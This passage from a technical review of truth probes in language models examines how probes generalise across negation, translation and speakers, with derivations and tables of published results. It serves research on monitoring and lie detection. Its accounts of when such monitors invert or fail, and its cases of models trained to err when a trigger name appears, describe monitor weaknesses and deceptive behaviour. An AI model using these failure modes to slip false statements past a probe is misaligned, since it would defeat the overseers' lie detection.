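| Affirmative statements on six other topics | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 |
| Affirmative statements on all seven topics, plus 550 negated statements about companies | – | 0.53–0.60 |

The second set of probes were trained on the affirmative version of every test fact and on negated statements about another topic, but they still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some property that matches truth in the training data but not in slightly more general cases.

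One listed candidate for what the probes track is "true and contains no negation". A probe that tracked exactly this would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time on those statements. The first set of probes did worse than that, so they must have tended to score false negated statements above true ones.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They collected true and false statements on six topics, added a negated version of each, and recorded Llama 3 8B's activations at the full stop in layer 12. They then approximated each activation as a sum of three parts:

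activation ≈ average + τ t_G + τ *p* t_P

The average is over all statements with the same topic and polarity. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, pointing from false to true for both polarities. The vector t_P is a second direction whose sign also depends on polarity. The formula adds it for true affirmative and false negated statements, and subtracts it for the other two kinds.

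| Statement | τ | *p* | τ*p* | Activation minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Peru. | −1 | 1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Peru. | 1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τ*p* is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" deleted, which in these examples means that the city and the country match. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that a model might represent something similar alongside truth, a "close association" between names such as "Beijing" and "China".

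Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares on all but one topic and tested them on the remaining one. Classifying by t_G was accurate for both polarities, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements but wrong on nearly all negated ones. They found the same structure in Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B.

When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Individual topics therefore seem to have their own cues, which the formula leaves out.

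### When an affirmative probe transfers, fails or inverts

The model predicts what will happen to a probe trained only on affirmative statements. Suppose the probe's weights are the average true activation minus the average false one. The averages cancel, which leaves:

*w* = (t_G + t_P) − (−t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P)

Among negated statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's separation on them, meaning the average score of true statements minus that of false ones, is therefore:

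separation = 2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

Here ‖t_G‖² is the squared length of t_G. The terms that contain both vectors cancel, so the result holds for any angle between them. The probe transfers if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and inverts if t_P is longer.

Three small cases illustrate this, with all averages set to zero. The AUROCs are calculated for activations in which each entry also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

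| | Transfer | Chance | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_G | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| t_P | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| *w* | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Average score, true and false affirmative | 10 and −10 | 4 and −4 | 10 and −10 |
| Average score, true and false negated | 6 and −6 | 0 and 0 | −6 and 6 |
| AUROC, affirmative | above 0.99 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| AUROC, negated | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

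All three probes score very well on affirmative statements, and the first and third have the same average score on them. No amount of affirmative test data would show which of them inverts on negated statements.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a real case close to the third column. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction fitted to both polarities reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this cosine implies that t_P was about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

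The derivation covers only ranking. Negated statements have a different average activation from affirmative ones, which shifts all their scores by the same amount and can put many of them on the wrong side of a frozen cutoff. Bürger and colleagues found that the two polarities need slightly different cutoffs, and their full method, TTPD, uses a second direction to detect negation and adjust for the difference.

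Logistic regression can give a different result on the same activations because, as Marks and Tegmark point out, it tilts its weights away from directions in which the activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth. They prove that, with unlimited data and equal variation among true and false statements, its direction is the difference of means corrected for that variation. The formula above then still holds, but each vector's length must be measured relative to the variation along it.

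If the standard deviation in the inversion case is 1 in the first entry and 4 in the second, dividing each entry of *w* = (2, 4) by its variance gives (2, 0.25). True negated statements then score 1.5 on average and false ones −1.5, so logistic regression classifies negated statements correctly where the difference of means reverses them. A tester should therefore report the type of probe with the result and not assume that another type would behave the same way.

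### The same probe at different layers

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeated the polarity test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with logistic regression probes trained on affirmative city statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

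The paper also measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of the two directions:

| Layer | Share along t_G | Share along t_P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger than t_P's | declining |

If the two directions are at right angles and the data are balanced, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths in the derivation. The formula then predicts inversion at layer 7, chance at layer 12 and transfer at layer 16. The probes showed the same order, although the match can only be rough because they used logistic regression.

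An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, which it can only do by responding to whether the city and country match. A probe that detected only the word "not" would give all negated statements similar scores and have an AUROC near 0.5. The result therefore doesn't quite fit the paper's interpretation that the early layers capture mainly a sentence's polarity.

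Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, where they found two equally prominent directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* argues that these are a transitional stage, not a universal property of the model. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama 2 13B. Affirmative and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

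Choosing a layer by its score on affirmative statements is therefore risky, because in Llama 3.1 8B that score is nearly the same at layers 5 and 20. Choosing a late layer does not fully solve the problem either, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last eight layers of a 60-layer model, and Vicidomini's inversion occurred halfway through a smaller one. Researchers should choose the layer using a separate set with both polarities, or at least run the polarity test at several layers.

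### Does the model or the probe fail?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They argue that the inconsistency lies in the language model and that simple probes work well if the model represents truth consistently. To test this, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics and scored them on the negated versions.

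| Model | Topics with successful transfer (AUROC above 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and on most of them the type of probe made almost no difference. This is good evidence that a more elaborate classifier would not have fixed the problem. There is much less evidence that weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth.

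Bao and colleagues tested one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12 or 13, about where the two directions are equally prominent and an affirmative probe should be near chance. The probe might well have passed on more topics a few layers later. More importantly, an affirmative probe can fail even when a general truth direction exists. The probe for Llama 2 13B failed on two topics, yet Bürger and colleagues found a direction in that model that works for both polarities. The probe had mixed that direction with another one because its affirmative training data didn't distinguish the two.

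A reference probe trained on negated statements, or on both polarities, would have shown which explanation applies to each model. None of these studies tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear how often probes trained on affirmative statements fail on larger models.

### Why training on both polarities works

If half the training statements are affirmative and half are negated, with equal numbers true and false in each half, the difference of means is the average of 2(t_G + t_P) and 2(t_G − t_P). The t_P terms cancel, so the probe's weights are 2t_G. The label "true with 'not' deleted" from the second section no longer coincides with truth, so training no longer rewards a probe for tracking it.

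Training on both affirmative and negated statements works well when the statements are simple. Bürger and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each and tested on topics left out of training. Logistic regression averaged 94.5% accuracy and TTPD, a specialized method, averaged 93.9%, so the training data mattered more than the specialized method.

A handful of negated examples may not be enough. If a share *a* of the training statements is affirmative, the weights are:

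*w* = 2(t_G + (2*a* − 1) t_P)

With 90% affirmative statements, *w* is 2(t_G + 0.8 t_P), which still contains most of t_P. In the inversion case above, a difference-of-means probe would continue to invert until negated statements made up more than 37.5% of the training data. This may help explain the second row of Levinstein and Herrmann's results. Their training data had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so about 3% of it was negated. Their probes were small neural networks, to which the formula doesn't strictly apply, but training on such imbalanced data would have done little to teach them how "not" works.

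The negated statements also need truth labels. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method of Burns and colleagues, which trains a probe without labels, on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. A probe can meet that method's training objective perfectly by scoring every statement with "not" near 0 and its partner near 1, whichever of the two is true. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was only 55%. Bürger and colleagues reached 82.3% accuracy on new topics with the same method, but their results varied far more between training runs than those of logistic regression.

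### Forms of negation that "not" leaves out

Once negated statements are part of the training data, polarity is no longer held out, and a good score on new sentences with "not" says little about other ways to deny something. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) separates negation by words such as "not", "no" and "none" from negation by prefixes and suffixes, and from implicit negation, which has no negating word at all. A tester can write true and false examples of each, along with some related forms:

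| Form | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" | Paris is not in Peru. | Paris is not in France. |
| Opposite word | Paris is outside Peru. | Paris is outside France. |
| Prefix | Spiders are invertebrates. | Horses are invertebrates. |
| Implicit negation | Austria lacks a coastline. | Portugal lacks a coastline. |
| Double negation | It is not true that Paris is not in France. | It is not true that Paris is not in Peru. |
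| "No" as an answer | Is Paris in Peru? No. | Is Paris in France? No. |
| Conjunction | Paris is in France and Lima is in Peru. | Paris is in France and Lima is in Spain. |

Opposite words are the most important addition, because they can reverse a probe's ranking without any negating word, as happened in Marks and Tegmark's smaller model between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Training on both polarities may help here too. Bürger and colleagues found that number comparisons in Llama 3 8B separate along t_G but not along t_P, as if the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated. TTPD, trained without any comparisons, classified 98% of "larger than" and 97% of "smaller than" statements correctly. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 87%, but its accuracy varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 13 points, so some of its probes must have done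 poorly.

Models may process different negating words with some of the same components. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced the smallest GPT-2 model's sensitivity to negation to a few components in layers 4 to 6, which respond similarly to "not", "never", "doesn't" and "can't". Disabling them weakened this sensitivity on the paper's template sentences but slightly strengthened it on more natural text. So even for explicit negation, a test built from one template may not predict behaviour on ordinary sentences. The paper did not test double negation.

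Double negations need careful labeling, since "not unhappy" doesn't mean "happy". The example in the table avoids this problem because each "not" applies to a whole factual claim. It can also expose a probe that has learned to reverse its score if a statement contains "not", since that probe would get the double negation wrong.

The available evidence on implicit negation concerns language models' own judgements, not probes. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to detect false content in negated text, then added a few items with phrases such as "hardly" and "fails to" and words such as "impossible". It concludes that tests with explicit negation alone underestimate how vulnerable models are, but its results were mixed. With the added items, the loss from negation became smaller for Llama 2 and slightly smaller for Mistral on dialogue.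 The results still support testing the forms of negation separately, because models had different weaknesses.

Conjunctions and disjunctions, which join claims with "and" or "or", require a model to combine two judgements. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, TTPD averaged 75.1% on them after training on single claims of both polarities, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression. The way the data were built makes it hard to tell whether these figures show partial success.

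Bürger and colleagues made each claim true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71) so that half the conjunctions would be true. A classifier that judged the second claim perfectly and ignored the first would be right when both claims were true (50% of cases) and when the second was false (another 29%), for an accuracy of 79%. A similar calculation gives 75% for most of the disjunctions. An average of 75.1% is therefore no evidence that a probe combines the two claims. A better test would use only conjunctions whose second claim is true, so that the label depends entirely on the first.

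The best layer can also change. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on both polarities and tested them on 14 unseen datasets that included conjunctions, disjunctions and more varied facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on simple template sentences. In Gemma 2 9B, TTPD was stable from layer 21 on, while logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer.

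### Is t_G a basic feature?

A direction that works for both polarities could still fail under some other change. In the online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G is an elementary feature of the model or a sum of several others, in which case the probe might fail on, for example, French text. The reply was that no one can rule this out without testing every possible shift, but that t_G had still worked on new topics, new types of statement, role-play scenarios with an incentive to lie, and sentences that end in "!" instead of a full stop.

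Marks had raised a more general form of this worry in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things holds. The post reports that models linearly represent XORs of many pairs of features, even useless pairs such as "is true" and "mentions bananas". If no training sentence mentions bananas, then "is true" and "is true XOR mentions bananas" have the same value on every example, and a linear probe may learn a mixture of the two. In sentences that do mention bananas, the XOR feature has the opposite value to "is true".

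The polarity problem has this structure because t_P corresponds, up to sign, to the XOR of truth and "contains 'not'". Researchers can easily balance training data for "not", but they can't balance it for every feature a model represents, so Marks saw little hope of solving the general problem by adding data.

A commenter replied that most such combinations should be much less prominent than basic features, because they arise by accident or have little use to the model. The combination of truth with "contains 'not'" is an exception, since a model needs something like it to interpret negation. Marks agreed that the strangest combinations probably have little influence.

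The derivation for polarity makes this disagreement measurable. Suppose that the t_G learned from English text is the sum of two vectors, *u* + *v*, and that *v* reverses in French. A tester can estimate only the sum from English data. The separation of a difference-of-means probe on French text would be proportional to ‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖², so *v* seriously harms the probe's performance only if it is nearly as long as *u*. A tester can estimate this separation for any suspected feature by computing the difference of means under both conditions and taking the dot product of the two vectors. A negative result predicts that the probe's classifications will be inverted, and a result near zero predicts chance accuracy. This test applies whether or not the model has a truly basic truth feature.

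So far, these arguments support treating t_G as the part of the truth signal that persisted across the particular variations in its training data. The evidence doesn't show that t_G is universal, but on most shifts it also hasn't failed catastrophically, as Marks thought any constant feature might.

### How much a polarity result is worth

Few tests are cheaper. For template sentences, a short script can add "not" and reverse the labels, and a tester with 100 facts gets 200 new statements without looking up anything. The result means more when a reference probe, trained on negated versions of the training facts, accompanies it:

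| Frozen probe on negated statements | Reference probe | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | High | The probe tracks whether the claim without "not" is true | Retrain on equal numbers of both polarities |
| Near 0.5 | High | The two directions cancel, or the probe responds to something that negation disrupts | Retrain in the same way and compare several layers |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | This layer may not represent whether negated statements are true | Check the model's own answers, then try later layers |
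| High | High | The probe doesn't depend mainly on matching names or likely text | Test opposite words, implicit negation and the other axes |

A clear failure on a polarity test is informative because it identifies a specific fault, which is usually simple to fix. A pass rules out much less, because negation separates truth from properties of the words, such as how often two names occur together, but not from properties of the whole claim. "Paris is not in Peru" is true, but it is also widely believed, easy to verify and what an honest assistant should say, while "Paris is not in France" is none of these. A probe that tracks common belief would therefore pass every polarity test built from uncontroversial facts, and could still score a popular misconception as true.

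## Holding out language: translation, mixed-language text and unequal knowledge

Unlike negation, translation replaces nearly every word of a statement but leaves its label unchanged, so a truth probe trained on English should rank French statements by truth as accurately as English ones. If it doesn't, the cause may be the probe, gaps in the model's factual knowledge in French, or mistakes in the French labels.

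### Transfer, retraining and pooling

Studies of probes in several languages use three different designs, and only the first one holds out language:

| Design | Training | Test | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | English | French | The English probe works in French |
| Retraining | French | French | French activations contain usable information |
| Pooling | English and French | English and French | One probe can learn both languages |

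Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MultiHaluDet*, claim to show transfer between languages but don't describe a test of it. They translated two English sets of correct and hallucinated (made-up) answers into French, Bangla and Amharic. On the first set, their detector for Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. However, they describe five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, and never specify a training language that differs from the test language. If the folds mixed languages, translations of the same question may also have been in both the training and test data. The scores suggest that a detector can learn to spot hallucinations in each language, but they don't show that a detector trained on English works in Amharic.

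English sentences about another language aren't a language shift either. Marks and Tegmark's vocabulary statements, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'", are in English except for a single Spanish word. Bürger and colleagues did try real translations. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* that Bürger's team briefly tested English-trained probes on German statements and found some generalization.

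### What happens to a frozen probe

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, ran a proper transfer test. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's French answers to short factual questions were correct, then applied it to answers in five other languages. They also trained a reference probe in each language. The table shows four of the six languages, for the model Qwen3 8B on questions that people had translated:

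| Test language | Model's accuracy | French probe, AUROC | Reference probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | – |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The probe lost almost nothing in Spanish, a close relative of French, but 0.08 in English. The model answered more questions correctly in English than in any other language, so weaker knowledge can't explain that loss. On a second set of questions, the losses in these three languages were only 0.03 to 0.04.

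The probe ranked answers just as well in Spanish as in French, but its estimates of the probability that each answer is correct were less accurate, with a typical error of 0.20 in Spanish compared with 0.12 in French. As with negated statements, a different average activation can cause this, because it moves every score by the same amount relative to the frozen cutoff.

Xiao and colleagues trained probes to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?". They trained one probe in each of eight languages and tested it on all the others. Even at the layer where probes transferred best, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer. Because accuracy depends on the cutoff, part of that drop may come from applying the English cutoff to Khmer. If so, subtracting the average Khmer activation and adding the average English one should help.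 This correction needs no labels but works only if both sets contain similar shares of each class. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped and that a linear map fitted to pairs of translations closed most of the remaining gap.

They also found that probes trained in Khmer did about as well in other languages as in Khmer, while probes trained in languages with more data did badly in Khmer. A tester who can translate the training set may do better by training in the language with less data.

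### Changing the language and the questions separately

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, changed the language, the question set and then both. Their detector, a small neural network, predicts whether a model's own answer is wrong. It doesn't read the activations directly, but uses summary features such as how much they change from one layer to the next. The data were 772 questions from TruthfulQA, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, a separate set written in Arabic. The AUROCs for six models, averaged over six training runs, were:

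| Training → test | ALLaM | SILMA | Phi-4-mini | Ministral | Qwen2.5 | Aya | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changed** | | | | | | | |
| English → English | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| HalluScore → HalluScore | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| **Language changed** | | | | | | | |
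| English → Arabic | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Arabic → English | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| **Questions changed** | | | | | | | |
| Arabic → HalluScore | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore → Arabic | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| **Both changed** | | | | | | | |
| English → HalluScore | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
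| HalluScore → English | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Compared with training on the same kind of data as the test set, training in a different language lowered a detector's score by 0.13 on average, and training on different questions lowered it by about 0.03. Changing both gave average scores no lower than changing the language alone, although Alansari and colleagues call the combined change the hardest. Results also differed greatly between models. When trained on English and tested on Arabic, the detector for Phi-4-mini scored no lower, while the one for SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, did worse than chance.

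These detectors weren't fully frozen. When the test language differed from the training language, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the test features using the whole test set, because Arabic and English features had different ranges. A live monitor would need a batch of Arabic answers before it could do the same.

The HalluScore results also rest on very few correct answers. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.77% in all six runs. A detector that labelled every answer wrong would get the same score if 197 of the 206 test answers were wrong. That leaves nine correct answers, too few to conclude much from the difference between 0.57 and 0.72.

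### A reassuring result on mixed Hindi and English

Many Hindi speakers mix English words into their typed sentences, a style known as Hinglish. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained linear probes on Hindi or on English and tested them on Hinglish. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage, and the probes predicted whether each answer was faithful to it. Transfer AUROCs ranged from 0.876 to 0.991, and Singh concludes that the signal holds up well under mixing.

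This is hard to accept because Singh labeled an answer faithful if it shared enough words with a single reference answer. Mistral 7B was faithful on 60.9% of the English questions but on under 1% of the Hindi ones (17 of 2,242). Qwen2.5 7B fell from 81.5% to 3.3%. The models are probably worse at reading Hindi, but the instructions were in English, and a correct English answer to a Hindi question would share almost no words with a Hindi reference. If the models often answered Hindi questions in English, the labels would mostly reflect the language of the answer, which a probe could easily detect.

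Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 Hindi questions in English and 10 in Hindi. Sixty of the English answers and five of the Hindi ones are correct, but word-overlap grading accepts only the five correct Hindi answers. A probe that detects only whether an answer is in Hindi scores each accepted answer above the 90 English ones and level with the five wrong Hindi ones. Its AUROC is (90 + 2.5)/95 = 0.97 against the word-overlap labels, but would be 0.47 against the correct labels.

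Singh doesn't report the language of the answers, so this explanation is untested. It fits the result that probes trained and tested on Hindi did much better than those trained and tested on English. It doesn't fully explain why English-trained probes scored 0.92 to 0.94 on Hinglish answers but only 0.81 to 0.89 on English ones, since their training data probably contained few answers in Hindi. These probes may have relied on another feature that raises word overlap, such as whether the answer copies a short phrase from the passage. In any case, a higher score on unfamiliar data suggests that the labels for that data were easier to predict.

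The data also favored the Hindi-trained probes. Singh made every Hinglish item from a Hindi one by replacing some nouns, verbs and other content words with English dictionary translations. The Hindi probes were trained on all the Hindi items, including the original of each test item, which may be why they beat probes trained on Hinglish itself in four of six comparisons. Splitting the data by fact would have prevented this leak. Real Hinglish is also less regular than these items, with varied spellings and language switches in unexpected places.

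A better test would have Hindi speakers grade a sample of answers and would record the language of each one. The tester can then report the AUROC of a classifier that uses only the answer's language, and score the probe again on Hindi answers alone.

### Separating missing knowledge from a failing probe

Models often judge the same claim differently in different languages. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight models 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked whether each was true. On average, 15.7% of the claims that a model judged correctly in English got the wrong verdict in another language. Translation errors may explain some of these wrong verdicts, because the researchers used existing translations without reviewing them. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but DeepSeek 67B's AUROC still fell from 0.875 in English to 0.642 in Arabic.

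To find out whether a probe's lower score has the same cause, the tester can ask the model about each test fact in a plain setting, once in each language, and sort the facts by the result. In this invented example, two English-trained probes are each right on 95% of the English statements and 85% of the French ones:

| Facts the model gets right | Number | Probe A in French | Probe B in French |
|---|---|---|---|
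| In both languages | 160 | 95% | 85% |
| Only in English | 40 | 45% | 85% |
| All | 200 | 85% | 85% |

Probe A works in French on facts the model clearly knows. Probe B makes more errors even on those facts, so the probe or its cutoff is causing the extra errors. The main result should cover facts the model gets right in both languages. Results for the other facts should be reported separately rather than dropped, because users will ask about those facts too, and the facts a model knows in both languages tend to be the famous ones.

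Sorting facts by whether a model answers a single true-or-false question correctly in each language counts some lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that guesses independently in two languages is right in both a quarter of the time. Requiring it to judge both the true and the false version correctly in each language reduces this to one in sixteen, and an open question such as "Which country is Strasbourg in?" makes a lucky answer even less likely.

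A model may have the relevant knowledge even when its verdict is wrong. Ahmad and colleagues also trained a new probe in each language. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the model's own verdicts in Arabic had an AUROC of 0.523, barely above guessing, but the Arabic-trained probe reached 0.871. Across all eight models, they attribute 0.026 of the 0.046 gap between English and the other languages to weaker information in the activations, and 0.021 to the models using that information less. The facts in the table's second row therefore need a reference probe too, to show whether the French activations contain information that Probe A misses.

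Ahmad and colleagues then shifted and rotated the activations for each language to line up with the English ones, a method they call RoSh. This raised the small Llama model's score for Arabic verdicts from 0.523 to 0.841. It also reduced the share of claims judged correctly in English but not in translation from 15.7% to 12.3%. The truth signal may therefore point in different directions in different languages, which would also harm a frozen English probe, though they didn't test one. An unrestricted linear map fitted to the same 750 pairs of claims made verdicts worse than no correction. Xiao and colleagues had much better results with such a map, possibly because they had over 10,000 training questions in most languages.

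Sorting by known facts works only if the tester supplies the statements. If the probe judges the model's own answers, keeping only the facts the model answers correctly would remove every wrong answer. In that case, the best available check is to compare the probe with a reference probe, as in the French experiment above.

A probe can also do worse because the cue it relied on is weaker in the new language. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured how well text likelihood alone separates true from false statements in matched translations. The AUROC was 0.73 in English, between 0.65 and 0.68 in five other European languages, and about 0.55 in Hindi and Thai. A probe that tracked likelihood would get worse in Hindi without inverting, much as it would if the model knew less in Hindi. Negated statements distinguish these explanations better, so the tester should run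 the polarity test in the new language too.

### When the labels get worse

The labels for a model's own answers usually come from another language model, and these judges are less reliable in some languages. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had TruthfulQA professionally translated and compared several judges with human evaluators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The best judge had a κ of 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque, while an older judge had a κ of 0.71 in English and 0.20 in Basque.

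If the human labels are correct, half the answers are true and the judge's errors are random, a probe whose real AUROC is *A* will appear to have:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + κ × (*A* − 0.5)

A probe with a real AUROC of 0.90 in both languages would score 0.80 in English and 0.74 in Basque if the best judge labelled the answers. With the older judge's labels it would score 0.78 and 0.58, so it would appear to do far worse in Basque entirely because of the labels. Native speakers should therefore grade a sample in every test language. Kyriakou and colleagues did this and found that their judge agreed with the final human labels on 90.3% of answers, though less often in Japanese.

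Supplied statements usually keep their truth labels when translated, but not always. For example, translators had to add "in English" to a TruthfulQA question about what "coma" originally stood for so that it would make sense. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found good machine translation adequate for such benchmarks, so a tester can translate automatically and have a speaker of the target language check the items that involve wordplay, names or local law.

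### Languages and lies still to be tested

A frozen probe often keeps most of its ability to rank answers when it is transferred between widely used languages, especially related ones. However, its cutoff needs checking, and the result for one model may not hold for another. The transfer tests described here used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and mostly ones with 7 to 14 billion.

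There is little evidence for less widely used languages. Khmer has a transfer test, but it covers false premises rather than truth. The Amharic results come from a study that doesn't describe a transfer test, and the work on Basque concerns models' answers and judges, not probes. A good score in French is no reason to trust a probe in any of these languages.

None of these studies tested deliberate lies in a language that the detector hadn't been trained on. To keep honest mistakes out of such a test, the tester should start with claims that the model judges correctly in both languages, give it the same reason to deceive in each, and apply the frozen detector to the replies. If the detector catches the English lies but misses the Arabic ones, the model's lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

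## Holding out the speaker: characters, personas and the listener's expectations

A speaker test keeps the claim the same and changes who makes it or who hears it. A truth probe trained on plain statements may later be used on the same claims made by a medieval physician, a sales character, or an assistant that agrees with whatever the user says. Speaker tests are harder to interpret than the other held-out tests because the right label can change with the speaker, so the tester has to choose a label before collecting any data.

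### Three labels for one sentence

Suppose a model plays a character who says, "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The tester can label the sentence by the facts, by what the model believes as an ordinary assistant, or by what the character believes. These labels come apart in different ways:

| Assistant's usual answer | Character who makes the claim | By the facts | By the assistant's beliefs | By the character's beliefs |
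|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | A tourist who thinks it is Sydney | false | false | true |
| Sydney, by mistake | A bus driver from Canberra | false | true | false |
| Canberra | A swindler who knows it is Canberra | false | false | false |

The factual label suits a monitor for errors. The character's beliefs matter for judging whether the character is sincere, for example in a game where players deceive each other. For lie detection, von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant's beliefs, so by their standard the model is lying in the top row even though the tourist isn't.

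One objection is that acting isn't lying, and von Klinski and colleagues accept that such replies are not clear examples of deception. They justify the label by arguing that the user is exposed to the falsehood either way, but that argument depends on whether readers take the claim at face value. Customers of a shop whose assistant plays "Max, your friendly expert" probably will. On an interactive fiction site, a detector with this label would flag every villain's false statements.

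Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so the factual label and the assistant label always agree in their data. Results on this data therefore cannot show which label a probe tracks. Separating the two requires questions that the model consistently gets wrong in its ordinary role, such as questions about popular misconceptions.

### Early evidence, 2023–2024

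The first tests of truth probes across different speakers used models that are now several generations old. The results were encouraging for probes trained with labels but discouraging for those trained without them.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 tasks. Each of the resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

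| Sum in the prompt | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 37 + 45 = 82 | true | false |
| 37 + 45 = 92 | false | true |
| 37 + 45 = 87 | false | false |

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn either, as in the ally and rival game. To find out which, they scored the probes only on items where Alice and Bob disagree, as in the top two rows. An AUROC of 1 means the probe's output matches the correct answer, and 0 means it matches Bob's.

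In middle layers, the probes' outputs usually matched the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also didn't match the model's output in Alice's prompts. Both results suggest that the activations represent an answer the same way whichever name is in the prompt.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling that a probe recovers, using the same formula as Garg's share of headroom. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the baseline is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. In the hardest test, probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, against a baseline of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. When training and testing both included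 questions of all difficulties, it recovered 89%. A reference probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts reached 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's, which shows that the model's knowledge was still present in Bob's prompts.

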